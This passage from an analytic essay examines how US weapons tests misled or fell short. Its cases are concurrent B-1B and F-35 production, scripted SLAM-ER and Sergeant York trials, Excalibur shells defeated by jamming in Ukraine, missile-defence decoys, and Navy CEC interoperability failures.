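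The study also does not measure whether the weapons worked, a major omission for the B-1B. The bomber entered service on its planned date, and in 1989 the Air Force put its total cost at $20.3 billion in 1981 prices, about 99 per cent of the limit. It would have been one of the best programs in Glass's table, with a concurrency of 100, a cost of 99 and a delay of 0.

Measuring delay against the plan has the opposite bias. Suppose a sequential program is scheduled to take 10 years and slips by 10 per cent, while a concurrent one is scheduled to take 6 years and slips by 50 per cent. The concurrent program looks five times worse on this measure, but it delivers after 9 years instead of 11. A fair test would compare each concurrent program with a sequential plan for the same weapon. Glass suggested that Congress ask the Pentagon to prepare such plans for its most important concurrent programs,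 though they would take a lot of work.

In *From EMD to Milestone C and Beyond*, Shackelford (2021) compared eight aircraft programs, including the B-1B and the F-35 fighter, as they moved from development into production. Shackelford, a retired Air Force general, found four recurring problems: insufficient testing before the production decision, poor communication, unstable requirements and funding, and bad management decisions. Only the F/A-18E/F avoided all four, and it was a lower-risk development of an existing aircraft. Each of the other seven had at least three, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of testing.

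### Successes and changes of policy

Some concurrent programs succeeded. The Pentagon approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and the program met its most important goals in the 1960s without large cost increases or delays. The Defense Science Board also counted the Polaris and Minuteman missile programs as successes. Bodilly thought that concurrency could work if the technical risk was low, the need was urgent, the staff were highly skilled and the program had a lot of autonomy. Polaris and Minuteman were technically ambitious, so low risk can hardly explain their success, and the money and freedom to deal with problems may have mattered more.

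Official policy on concurrency has changed several times. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara encouraged it by awarding a single fixed-price contract for both development and production. One result was the C-5 transport aircraft, whose wings cracked in July 1969, six months after the Air Force had agreed to buy a second batch. That year David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, concluded that "program after program was in trouble from a common fault", which was starting production before engineers had finished development. He introduced a "fly before buy" policy, which required prototypes to pass tests first.

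By 1977 people were complaining that weapons took too long, and the Defense Science Board recommended more concurrency. After problems with the B-1B and the Sergeant York, a presidential commission, again led by Packard, recommended prototypes and early operational testing. Congress then passed the rule that bars programs from going beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. But at about the same time, the Pentagon changed its regulations to let programs win approval for production at the start of full-scale development, earlier than ever before.

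### The F-35 and missile interceptors

Lockheed Martin began producing the F-35 in 2006, but Shackelford noted that by 2021 the aircraft had still not formally passed the Pentagon's production milestone. Its most recent problems come from Technology Refresh 3, a package of new computer hardware and software. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new aircraft because the package was not ready. It resumed a year later, partly to avoid leaving more than 100 aircraft, worth some $9 billion, parked at the factory, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD’s Largest Weapons Program* (2025). The package was due in April 2023, but NGAUS's *F-35 Fighter Program Faces Further Delays* gave 2026 as the new date. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that Block 4, the wider upgrade that depends on the package, was over $6 billion above its original estimate and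 at least five years late. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reported that the share of time an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. Spare parts were short, but Air Force officials also blamed part of the 2025 decline on accepting aircraft with unfinished software. The newer jets still could not fly in combat, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*, so the Pentagon will have to finish them after delivery.

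The Pentagon has also built missile interceptors while still testing them. In 2002 President George W. Bush called for a limited defence of the United States by 2004 or 2005. The first interceptors for the resulting Ground-based Midcourse Defense system later needed expensive retrofits, which were still under way in 2012, according to a SpaceNews editorial on GAO's findings. An enhanced version also needed a retrofit, which halted production and added several years to the schedule. The cost of confirming that this version worked rose from $236 million to $1 billion. Supporters of early deployment argued that an unproven defence was better than none. That argument could justify building a few interceptors for emergencies, if they have a reasonable chance of working, but it is weaker as a reason to continue production before tests have shown whether they work.

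## The SLAM-ER missile: tests arranged to succeed

THAAD and the B-1B went into flight tests or production after too little testing. The Navy's SLAM-ER missile, by contrast, went through more than 6,200 tests, and its early results were promising. But when ordinary Navy crews took over for operational testing in 1999, only 5 of their 11 firings succeeded. GAO found that the program had designed some of the earlier flights more to succeed than to show how mature the missile was.

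SLAM-ER (Standoff Land Attack Missile-Expanded Response) is a cruise missile that aircraft launch from beyond the reach of a target's air defences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Missiles for Standoff Attack*, it has a range of at least 150 nautical miles, compared with just over 50 for the older SLAM. The pilot helps to aim it. In an early full-length test that FlightGlobal described, the missile followed five planned waypoints, climbed, and switched on an infrared seeker, which forms images from heat. The missile sent these images by radio to the launch aircraft, 150 km away. The pilot put a cursor on the aim point, and the seeker locked on 11 km from the target. At 240 metres a second, a typical speed for a subsonic missile, it would cover that distance in about 46 seconds. A hit therefore depends on a warm enough target, a working video link and a pilot who can use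 the images quickly.

### What the 6,200 tests covered

The program manager told GAO that the missile had gone through a disciplined, step-by-step process. The program had identified its riskiest technologies early, including a new way of deploying the wings. Experts at Johns Hopkins University modelled the wings, and wind-tunnel tests refined them. Programmers built and tested the software in increments, and an independent team reviewed it. The program ran more than 3,490 hardware tests on components and subsystems and over 1,800 software simulations. Together these made up about 85 per cent of all its tests. Only 12 tests were ground tests of the complete system.

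This is a reasonable defence. GAO itself recommends testing in steps, and none of the failures it described involved the wings. In the first flights the missile did everything except fire, and it seemed excellent at finding targets. By June 1998 the manufacturer, Boeing, was reporting five successful development tests and praise from the test pilots (Boeing, 1998).

The step-by-step plan left out the known faults of the original SLAM: signal interference, blurred images and trouble finding the target. Most of the staff had worked on that missile, so they were well placed to know about them. GAO wrote that these faults had made users reject the older missile, although the Navy used it in combat in 1991 and 1999. Testers repeatedly asked the program manager to investigate the faults, but the manager, under pressure over money and time, disregarded the requests. All three faults reappeared in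 operational testing, where they shortened the distance from which pilots could fire.

The flights that did take place also made the missile look better than it was. The test pilots and maintenance crews knew it so well that they could work around faults such as frozen video. If testers record only whether the missile hit, a flight with such a fault can still count as a success, but a pilot who has never seen the fault may have less than a minute to deal with it. The crews also kept the test missiles in the best possible condition.

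For one test, the ground crew heated the target area to help the seeker, which distinguishes a target from its surroundings by the difference in temperature. GAO listed this among the signs that the program had arranged its tests to succeed. Heating a target is sometimes legitimate, because a derelict truck on a test range is colder than one with its engine running, and warming it could make the test more realistic.

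As in THAAD's laboratory tests, hardware and software versions did not always match. The configuration kept changing even during the operational tests, so the 11 firings, 5 of them successful, may have tested several slightly different versions of the missile.

### The Navy's account and the second test

In August 1999 the U.S. Navy's *Navy to Procure 30 SLAM-ER Missiles* (1999), archived by NAVAIR, announced another batch of low-rate production. It said that the missile had "performed well in operational tests" and that only a few upgrades remained to be tested. But Flight International reported that the Navy had kept SLAM-ER in low-rate production because its flight tests were less than satisfactory. Boeing (2000) attributed the delay to "several minor suitability upgrades". Pentagon evaluators also judged the missile effective but not suitable after an operational evaluation, according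 to Aviation Week's *SLAMMED*. That judgment is hard to reconcile with GAO's account, because failing to find the target is a problem with effectiveness.

Two test organisations criticised the missile's performance, and program officials came to believe the testers wanted the program cancelled. The Navy then modified the data link, changed the software to make targets easier to find, and replaced several unreliable parts. In October a modified missile hit a simulated radar truck, according to the U.S. Navy's *SLAM-ER Moves Another Step Closer to Full Rate Production* (1999).

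An independent Navy squadron ran a second operational test between November 1999 and January 2000. NAVAIR's *SLAM-ER hurdles past OPEVAL* (2000) reported four direct hits in four flights, while Flight International reported four in five. The Navy's test command rated the missile effective and suitable, and full-rate production began in June. The repairs probably helped, but the second test was small. A missile that hit half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of hitting on all four flights, and a 3 in 16 chance of hitting on at least four of five.

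### Controlled tests and scripted tests

Controlling the conditions of a test is legitimate. To learn how much heat contrast a seeker needs, engineers can warm a target to 2, 5 and then 10 degrees above its background and record the distance at which the seeker locks on each time. Because they hold everything else constant, they know that the contrast caused any change in distance. Expert crews also help, because they make fewer mistakes that could affect the result.

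A scripted test may use the same warm target and expert crew as a controlled test, but its organisers choose them to secure a hit and then present the hit as proof of how the missile will perform in combat. The same flight can be a good controlled test or a misleading demonstration, depending on what its organisers claim it shows. SLAM-ER's program manager said in Boeing's announcement that "operational test requirements are much different from flight test requirements". Because of that difference, success in the early flights was weak evidence that the missile was ready for ordinary crews.

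Favourable test conditions can make hits much weaker evidence that a missile is good. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a good missile hits in 90 per cent of realistic tests and a poor one in 45 per cent. Each hit then doubles the odds that the missile is good, and five hits in a row multiply them by 2⁵, or 32. If expert crews and warm targets raise the hit rate to 95 per cent for the good missile and 90 per cent for the poor one, each hit multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Five hits then multiply them by about 1.3, so they provide almost no evidence.

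### The Sergeant York's targets

The Army wanted the Sergeant York, a radar-directed anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, to protect its tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. Because the radar, guns and chassis were adapted from existing equipment, the Army planned little testing before production. In mid-1984 the Secretary of Defense ordered an extra five-day trial. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Military Systems in a High Stakes Environment* (Moyer, 2010), an MIT undergraduate thesis, the mock helicopters used as targets could not turn their rotors fast enough for the tracking radar, which relied on motion, to lock on, so in that respect the test was harder than combat. Press reports said the gun succeeded only after testers had attached radar reflectors to the target, which made the test easier than combat. The Army said that critics had misinterpreted the results.

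The Army held two larger tests of the gun in 1985, with very different results. In developmental testing, the gun met 141 of 163 specifications, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986). The operational test was the first attempt to judge it in a realistic battle. Helicopters stayed beyond the gun's range and fired on the troops it was supposed to protect, who suffered heavy losses. The contractor's warranty covered only the specifications, under the controlled conditions of developmental testing. The Army could therefore have had no claim against the company for a gun that met all 163 specifications but protected nobody.

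Evaluators then disagreed about the results of the operational test, which had 51 valid 30-minute trials. The Army had said the gun would be effective if it reduced friendly losses by 27 to 36 per cent compared with the existing Vulcan gun. One Army centre gave more weight to the roughly 1,200 opportunities to engage an aircraft, and judged the gun ineffective. Another Army agency left out trials in which it thought the aircraft posed no threat, and concluded that the gun met the criteria. The test office found the gun ineffective and unsuitable, and the Secretary of Defense cancelled the program. The Pentagon later said that the Army's final, more favourable assessment had used more and better data. That may be so, but leaving out trials after a test can bias the result as easily as heating a target can, even when there is a sensible reason to leave them out.

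Moyer contrasted the Sergeant York gun with the M-1 tank, which the Army developed at about the same time and also put into production early. During one operational test, the M-1 fired 4,689 rounds and drove 19,097 miles, against a plan of 2,500 rounds and 12,500 miles. When its tracks came off in deep sand and its hydraulics leaked, engineers fitted repairs to five tanks and drove each one 6,000 miles to check them. Connor (1984), testifying for GAO, told the Senate that a durability and reliability test of the Sergeant York had been meant to cover 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles. The gun fired about 3,600 rounds and travelled less than 300 miles. In its data sheet for Congress, the Army said only that there had been fewer events than planned.

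Moyer argued that the M-1's test data protected it from critics and that the Sergeant York might have survived with a better test plan. More testing would have revealed the gun's problems sooner. But the 1985 test produced a lot of data, and most of it counted against the gun. The M-1 was also easier to test realistically, because the Army could drive it through dust and sand and fire real shells at it. A realistic test of the Sergeant York required a target that flew and fought like a Soviet helicopter.

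### Why realistic targets are scarce

Almost thirty years later, the Navy had similar trouble with a networked air defence system, which lets a ship fire at targets beyond its own radar horizon using tracking data from elsewhere. The destroyer USS John Paul Jones made three successful live firings in June 2014. According to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization*, the test office's review of the Navy's main shipboard combat system, the firings showed a basic capability, but the conditions were not operationally realistic, the targets did not represent modern threats, and the scenarios were too easy to show that the system met the Navy's own requirements. The Navy had reasonably called the firings engineering demonstrations, but it planned to deploy the system in the next fiscal year, before anyone had determined how effective it would be against a realistic attack.

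Cost is one reason for using easy targets. A successful live firing often destroys the target, and a drone that imitates a fast, low-flying missile costs more than a simple one. GAO's *Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation* (1979), a review of six weapons, blamed inadequate testing on the expense, time and difficulty of staging tests, and on the fear that bad results would harm a program.

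Safety also limits how realistic tests can be. A target drone struck the cruiser USS Chancellorsville during developmental testing, and the repairs delayed the ship's operational test by about six months. A drone as fast and heavy as a modern anti-ship missile could have done much more damage. The Navy can avoid endangering a crew by using a remotely controlled test ship, but in 2014 it had none equipped with Aegis, the combat system under test. It therefore could not assess how likely an Aegis ship was to defeat a group of incoming missiles. Tests against single targets are a poor substitute. If a ship stops each missile with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, it will stop all four in a group only 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of the time. The real figure could be lower, because the same radar and crew must deal with all the missiles at once. A simulation could partly replace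 the missing tests, but the Navy had no agreed way to check it against reality at close range.

Anti-aircraft guns present a different safety problem. A piloted helicopter can use realistic tactics, but then the gunners have to simulate their shots. They can fire live shells at a drone, but it will probably fly more predictably.

Some targets are also hard to obtain. A navy seldom owns its enemy's newest missiles, so it has to build imitations based on intelligence, and missile-defence testers face the same problem with decoys. SLAM-ER's testers could get a target more easily. Early in 2000, Boeing (2000) announced that the Navy had fired a SLAM-ER with a live warhead at a retired cruiser near Puerto Rico. The target was a real warship, but it was empty and could not defend itself.

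These shortages strengthen the case for testing in steps, because a failed first attempt against a fast, evasive target may waste an expensive drone without showing which part was at fault. Starting with slow, predictable targets makes sense as long as harder tests follow before anyone relies on the system. DOT&E recommended that the Navy pay for an Aegis test ship and measure the networked system's performance against realistic anti-ship missiles as soon as possible.

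## Excalibur shells and missile defence: jamming and decoys in tests

An enemy who knows how a weapon finds its target can interfere with it by jamming its signals or using decoys. Testers of the US homeland missile defence have mostly left out realistic decoys. Testers of the US Army's Excalibur artillery shell did jam it, and its later versions passed, but years later Russian jammers defeated the shell in Ukraine.

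### How jamming defeats satellite guidance

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive, which gives a distance:

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite *i*, sᵢ is the satellite's position, x is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. The three coordinates of x and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A guided shell compares x with the target coordinates its crew loaded and moves its fins to correct its path. It also carries an inertial unit, which tracks the shell's motion without outside signals but becomes less accurate over time. According to *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence institute RUSI, the JDAM kit for guiding ordinary bombs can hit within 5 metres of a target with GPS and within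 30 metres on inertial guidance alone.

A jammer blocks GPS reception by overpowering the satellites' signals. A GPS signal travels 20,200 km and arrives at about −127 dBm, on a scale where every 10 units means a factor of ten in power. Russia's Zhitel jammer can transmit 10 kilowatts, or 70 dBm. Over 30 km with a clear line of sight, the jammer's signal loses at most 126 units, so it arrives at about −56 dBm, more than ten million times stronger than the satellite's.

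Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts. Delaying the signal by one millionth of a second adds 300 metres to the distance the receiver measures. Encryption makes the military signal hard to forge, although an expert told RUSI that an enemy might capture the real signal, alter it slightly and rebroadcast it. Encryption is also little help against a very powerful jammer. Some receivers may be able to ignore signals from the jammer's direction, but several jammers in different places can defeat that. Jamming also reveals the jammer's position and disrupts radios on the jammer's own side.

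### Excalibur's hit rate in Ukraine

The best-known figures come from *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), testimony to a House subcommittee in favour of faster software updates. Patt said that Excalibur hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 per cent of the time six weeks later. He credited the numbers to Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI.

In May 2024 The Washington Post reported a slower fall, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments. More than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but the hit rate dropped below 10 per cent over the next several months. The assessors relied on observed hits. They cautioned that the precise rate was unclear because crews later fired far fewer shells, many of which went unobserved.

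Neither account says how many shells were fired. If observers had seen 2 hits in 30 shots, for example, the hit rate would be 7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 22 per cent. Even the top of that range is far below the starting rate, so the fall was probably real. But the 6 per cent figure looks more precise than it is.

Jamming may not fully explain why Excalibur became less effective, since some Western guided shells that did not use GPS did too, for reasons that remain unclear. Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using Excalibur before the United States ended deliveries, partly because each shot needed slow calculations and programming.

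### What jamming the shell had faced

The Army planned three versions of the basic shell. DOT&E's *Excalibur Family of Artillery Projectiles* lists the accuracy the Army required of each in 2004, expressed as the radius within which half the shells should land.

| Version | Without jamming | With jamming | Tests under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia-1 | 20 m | No requirement | Not thorough before fielding |
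| Ia-2 | 20 m | 30 m | 26 shells in 2009, average miss under 10 m |
| Ib | 10 m | 20 m | Met its accuracy requirement in 2014 |

The Army approved early fielding of the first version of Excalibur in April 2005 after an urgent request from Iraq, according to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. *XM982 Excalibur Precision Engagement Projectile*, the office's later report to Congress, said that nobody had yet thoroughly evaluated the effect of GPS jamming. The omission seems to have done little harm in Iraq, where one group of artillery units had fired more than 76 shells by October 2009, with a reported accuracy better than 10 metres and 88 per cent reliability.

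For fiscal year 2008, DOT&E's *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles* still described a "significant risk" that no version would meet its requirements under jamming. The contractor redesigned the antennas and software. Between April and July 2009 the Army fired 28 shells of the second version, 26 of them under jamming, according to DOT&E's *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles* for the following year. Twenty-one worked properly. After the operational test in February 2010, DOT&E concluded that the shell could meet its requirements against "countermeasured targets" if the crew had an accurate target location. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* found that the third version was accurate enough with or without jamming, and that the median miss across all the shells was 2 metres.

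The public reports on these tests omit the power, number and position of the jammers. DOT&E explained in 2004 that a shell jammed near the target should continue on inertial guidance. If jamming prevents the shell from ever picking up GPS, it follows an unguided path and, for safety, does not explode on landing. A test with one jammer beside the target could therefore miss the more serious failure. Excalibur's design also dates from the 1990s, when jamming was less sophisticated, according to RAND engineer Michael Bohnert in Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*. The tests may well have been fair when the Army held them, but they are weak evidence of how the shell would perform against Russian jammers in 2023.

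### An omitted threat or an adapting enemy

Testers omit a threat when they leave out a countermeasure that the enemy already has or that testers could easily have foreseen. An enemy adapts when it changes its tactics or equipment after a fair test. Testers can fix an omission by adding the countermeasure to the test, but if the enemy keeps adapting, developers have to change the weapon and retest it each time. Adaptation is also a distribution shift, but one that an opponent creates on purpose, as when people alter an object to deceive an image classifier.

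The timing of a failure helps to tell the two apart, because a weapon that never faced the enemy's existing jammers should do badly from its first day. Excalibur did well at first, which suggests adaptation. But suppose a share *j* of the shells fly through strong jamming. The overall hit rate is then

H = (1 − j)·h₀ + j·h₁

where h₀ is the hit rate without jamming and h₁ the rate with it. If h₀ is 70 per cent and h₁ is zero, H falls to 6 per cent when *j* reaches about 91 per cent. Russia could have caused the fall by moving existing jammers to the right places, without improving them at all. In that case a test against those jammers would have revealed h₁ in advance, even though nobody could have predicted the date of the fall. A senior US defence official told the Post that the Pentagon had expected Russian electronic warfare to defeat some guided munitions. For Excalibur's first version,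 the threat was clearly omitted before fielding. For the later ones adaptation is the better explanation, though the missing details of the tests leave room for doubt.

The JDAM's suppliers adapted the bomb to jamming. Ukraine began using JDAMs in February 2023, and their success rate dropped within weeks. Some missed by three quarters of a mile. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance in May, but Russia added more jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its low in July. The rate still exceeded 60 per cent for much of the year. Ukrainian officials said they got no such fix for Excalibur and that the United States stopped sending it.

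A weapon with excellent test results can still have a low average hit rate if repairs are slow. Patt's figures can illustrate this if we assume, for simplicity, that the hit rate drops suddenly after six weeks. If a fix arrives six weeks later, the average hit rate over the 12 weeks is 38 per cent. If it takes until the end of the first year, the average for the year is about 13 per cent.

Drones follow the same pattern. Patt testified that Ukrainian units with their own programmers got about 50 per cent efficiency from their drones, while those that relied on companies for software changes struggled to reach 20 per cent. Units with programmers may be better in other ways too, so faster updates probably don't explain the whole difference.

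Success with one launcher is also weak evidence for another. Nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39 small bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets, according to the Ukrainian assessments, but a version launched from the ground by rocket proved ineffective. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said an adapted weapon had failed for several reasons, including jamming. Experts identified it as the ground-launched GBU-39. LaPlante said soldiers in such a fight will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside".

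### Why decoys work in space

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each one releases a kill vehicle, which steers into a nuclear warhead during the 20 to 30 minutes it coasts through space. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains why decoys make this hard. Gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally, and in space there is almost no air to slow the light ones, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead. Air separates them only below about 100 km, less than a minute before the warhead lands.

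The kill vehicle's infrared sensor first detects the objects as points of light, about a minute before impact. A telescope with a 20 cm mirror (an assumed size) at a wavelength of 10 micrometres can resolve a one-metre object only within about 16 km. At a closing speed of 10 km a second, that leaves less than two seconds before impact. Until then the kill vehicle must rely on brightness, apparent temperature and any tumbling motion. An attacker can make balloons that resemble the warhead in all these ways, or put the warhead inside a balloon so that it resembles the decoys.

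The chance of destroying the warhead is the chance of choosing the right object multiplied by the chance of hitting it. Suppose a kill vehicle hits 55 per cent of the objects it aims at, and a warhead travels with ten balloons that look identical to it. A single shot then has a 1/11 × 0.55, or 5 per cent, chance of destroying the warhead. Firing four shots at the same object would raise the chance of hitting it to 96 per cent if their failures were independent, but this would not help if the object were a balloon. According to the society, the defenders would fire four or five interceptors at every object they could not rule out. At four each, eleven objects would use up all 44 interceptors.

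### Which decoys the intercept tests used

In 1997 and 1998 the program flew sensors past groups of objects without trying to hit them. *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019) reports that the sensors could not distinguish some of the objects from the warhead. The later intercept tests used decoys that were easy to distinguish from it. GAO noted in 2002 that the program had cut back the decoys in later tests.

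Lewis and Grego (2021), in *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests*, list five hits in the first seven attempts, between October 1999 and October 2002. The targets in the early hits travelled with one large balloon, and those in 2002 with two small balloons as well. All seven interceptors took off between 2:22 and 4:39 p.m. local time. The Physical Society found that in every successful test the chosen time gave the kill vehicle a brightly sunlit target against a dark background.

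Engineers also gave the interceptor information that an enemy would hide. They made the decoys much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. The target carried a GPS beacon, whose data helped to plan the intercept, according to the Arms Control Association. Philip Coyle, who then led the test office, considered the beacon suitable for early developmental testing but not for deciding whether to buy the system. On 1 September 2000 President Clinton declined to authorise deployment, saying he lacked enough confidence in the technology and its effectiveness, according to the Arms Control Association's *August 2000 Pentagon Report on NMD Technology*.

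Coyle's position was reasonable because easy tests are a sensible first step, but harder ones did not follow. As of 2021, no flight test had included what the test office calls complex countermeasures. Of the 20 intercept tests since 1999, 11 succeeded, and only 2 used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile.

Official reviewers have disagreed about what this record proves. Early in 2016 the test office, DOT&E, said the interceptors could defend the country against a limited attack from North Korea or Iran. Within weeks, GAO concluded that the flight tests were "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. DOT&E now judges, in *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, that the system can defend against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures" when all its sensors are available. The Physical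 Society's panel expected the system's effectiveness in battle to be low.

The test office and the physicists disagree less than they appear to, because an attacker with only simple countermeasures is the easiest case. Agreement among the outside critics is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be, because Grego co-chaired the society's study, Coyle was a member of it, and its account of the decoys relies on Wright.

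### The Missile Defense Agency's reply

The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, reports 86 successes in 105 attempts, or 82 per cent, in its *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018). That total covers all its programs, including those against shorter-range missiles, and the homeland system's 55 per cent is the relevant figure for an attack on the United States. In May 2017, after the first intercept of an intercontinental-class target, the agency's director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, said the test was realistic and included decoys, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. The argument is about whether the decoys resembled the warhead, so their presence alone doesn't settle it.

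Lieutenant General Collins, the agency's director in 2026, told Congress that Israeli, American and partner forces had defeated large Iranian missile raids. These battles are better evidence than any scripted test of how well the Aegis, THAAD and Patriot systems used in them work, but poor evidence of how well the homeland interceptors would work, because those have to hit faster missiles in space among decoys.

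A stronger defence of the system is that good decoys may be hard to build. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* cites Britain's Chevaline program, which was expensive and slow, and criticises descriptions of decoys as simple balloons. The Physical Society accepts that an attacker might need flight tests to trust lookalike decoys, but it thinks engineers could ground-test a balloon around the warhead without being observed. In 1999, US intelligence agencies also judged that new missile states would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested intercontinental missiles.

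Recent tests have concentrated on other parts of the system. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency Tests GMD Ability to Engage More Rapidly* describes a December 2023 intercept test of an interceptor that can release its kill vehicle earlier. The test office lists no homeland intercept attempt in fiscal year 2025. Hair (2025), in *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*, reported that in June 2025 a new radar in Alaska tracked a live target resembling an intercontinental missile for the first time, but the intercept was only simulated. The replacement interceptor had passed two tests by August 2026, after motor problems delayed it by 18 months, according to Novelly (2026) in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*. It will carry several kill vehicles, so it can attack more objects, but that does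 not help it identify the warhead. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the first large tests of Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, checked software and the links between sensors and weapons.

### Why testers leave countermeasures out

A weapon's requirements sometimes don't mention jamming or decoys. The Army did not ask for the first Excalibur shells to resist jamming, so nobody had to show that they could. That was defensible when the shells were urgently needed in Iraq, but a weapon can stay in service long enough to be used against a very different enemy.

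Secrecy makes it harder to notice what tests leave out. The Pentagon has good reason to hide how much jamming power its weapons can withstand, but without that information outsiders cannot tell how hard a test was. Testers may also lack good intelligence about the enemy. The Physical Society, citing GAO, reported that the Missile Defense Agency had developed its own models of enemy missiles, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated. The test office has warned since 2021 that real threats develop faster than the targets and models that represent them.

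Full-strength jamming is difficult to practise in peacetime. A transmitter that overwhelms GPS 30 km away can also disrupt airliners and other civilian users, so American testers have to coordinate with the authorities that manage airspace and radio frequencies. Safety rules also prevent missile testers from flying targets along the paths that real missiles would take to the United States.

Each homeland intercept test also costs $200 million to $300 million, and few spare interceptors are available. In December 2024 the test office rejected the agency's test plan because it lacked resources for future flight tests. The agency has since obtained the money to replace one test ship and part of the money to replace a second. Simulation could cover more kinds of decoy, but in fiscal year 2024 the agency stopped funding the digital model that the test office considers necessary for a full assessment.

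The agency also has a reason to avoid a visible miss. It argues that successful tests discourage other countries from investing in missiles because they show that the United States can shoot them down. Engineers would learn more from a test with realistic decoys, but a failure would weaken that message.

Some programs do include electronic attack in their tests. In June 2025 the Army used a Patriot missile to destroy a manoeuvring target that carried jamming equipment. The test office still found that missile defence tests as a whole included too few realistic countermeasures, and that the agency often designed flight tests to demonstrate one new capability instead of recreating combat.

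## Hue City, Vicksburg and Gettysburg: ships whose systems did not work together

Weapons can fail because of the friendly systems around them, as well as because of enemy jammers and decoys. A US aircraft carrier sails with escort ships that share radar data. Their combat systems, the computers that track targets and direct weapons, differ from ship to ship. In 1998 the cruisers Hue City and Vicksburg missed a deployment because their computers did not work properly with a new data-sharing network. In December 2024 another cruiser, Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter after several of the systems that should have identified it had developed faults.

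### One air picture from many radars

A track is a combat system's running estimate of where one aircraft or missile is and where it is heading. On older data links, ships exchange finished tracks, and the receiving ship must work out whether an incoming track is an object it already follows or a new one, a step called correlation. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) describes how this went wrong in the 1980s. Ships knew their own positions only to within a few miles, and their radars were often misaligned with north. A radar misaligned by one degree places an aircraft 100 miles away about 1.7 miles from its true position. Two ships could therefore report one aircraft in two places, and the whole group would see two aircraft.

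Differences in software add to the confusion. Suppose two ships receive the same two reports of aircraft positions, 1.5 miles apart. The first ship's software merges reports less than 2 miles apart, so it displays one aircraft. The second ship's limit is 1 mile, so it displays two. If there is only one aircraft, the second ship has a duplicate, and if there are two, the first ship has lost one. A duplicate is dangerous because the "friendly" label may stay with one track while the other appears as an unknown aircraft.

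The Navy's answer was the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which engineers at Johns Hopkins University described in *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995). Ships on the network send each other radar measurements instead of finished tracks, and every ship processes the full set in the same way. More accurate radars get more weight, which in the standard method is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the radar's typical error. If one radar is accurate to 100 metres and another to 300, they get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined error is about 95 metres. The tracks also incorporate replies to identification friend or foe (IFF), the radio query a ship uses to recognise friendly aircraft. A ship can fire at a target that its own radar has never detected.

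But CEC only supplies the data. Engineers had to modify each type of combat system separately to use it, and ships kept their older data links. The combat systems therefore received tracks from both CEC and the older links, and handled them differently.

### Two cruisers miss their deployment

The Navy declared CEC operational in late 1996, following guidance from Congress, which had sped up the program after successful trials. Hue City and Vicksburg then received it, along with a $10 million upgrade of their computers. Richard Price, an analyst at GAO, said in Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* that the computers did not work together properly and the ships had only a limited ability to launch weapons. CEC had to connect old and new systems from different vendors, each with its own software and databases.

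The Navy kept both cruisers at home and postponed the decision on full-rate production. It also moved CEC's operational evaluation from fiscal year 1998 to 2000, but did not hold it until 2001. GAO recommended refusing $47.3 million for more CEC systems because it was too soon to buy them, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (1998). GAO noted that $26 million left over from the previous year would keep the production line going. At about the same time, the Navy found a similar problem in another group that was about to sail from Norfolk, but software engineers fixed it quickly enough for the group to deploy.

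The cruisers' problems were partly due to a gap in responsibility. Tom Pendergraft, a Navy official who worked on the problem, said interoperability had long been a general theme of systems development but seldom a specific requirement for any one program. A program office could therefore meet all its requirements and still deliver a system that did not work with the rest of the group. For years, operators had used workarounds such as shouting warnings to each other across the room.

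In mid-1998 the head of the Navy made one office in the Naval Sea Systems Command responsible for the problem (U.S. Naval Institute, 1999). That August he ordered that every carrier group's combat systems be certified as interoperable before the group deployed. The office set up a process that began 30 months before each deployment and ended with a land-based test of the whole group's systems. Fast communication lines linked laboratories in Virginia and California, which together simulated the exact mix of combat systems on the group's ships (U.S. Naval Institute, 2001). By early 2001 about ten groups had gone through the test. It revealed mismatches in identification friend or foe (IFF), faults in the data links, and software routines that worked only with particular versions of a combat system.

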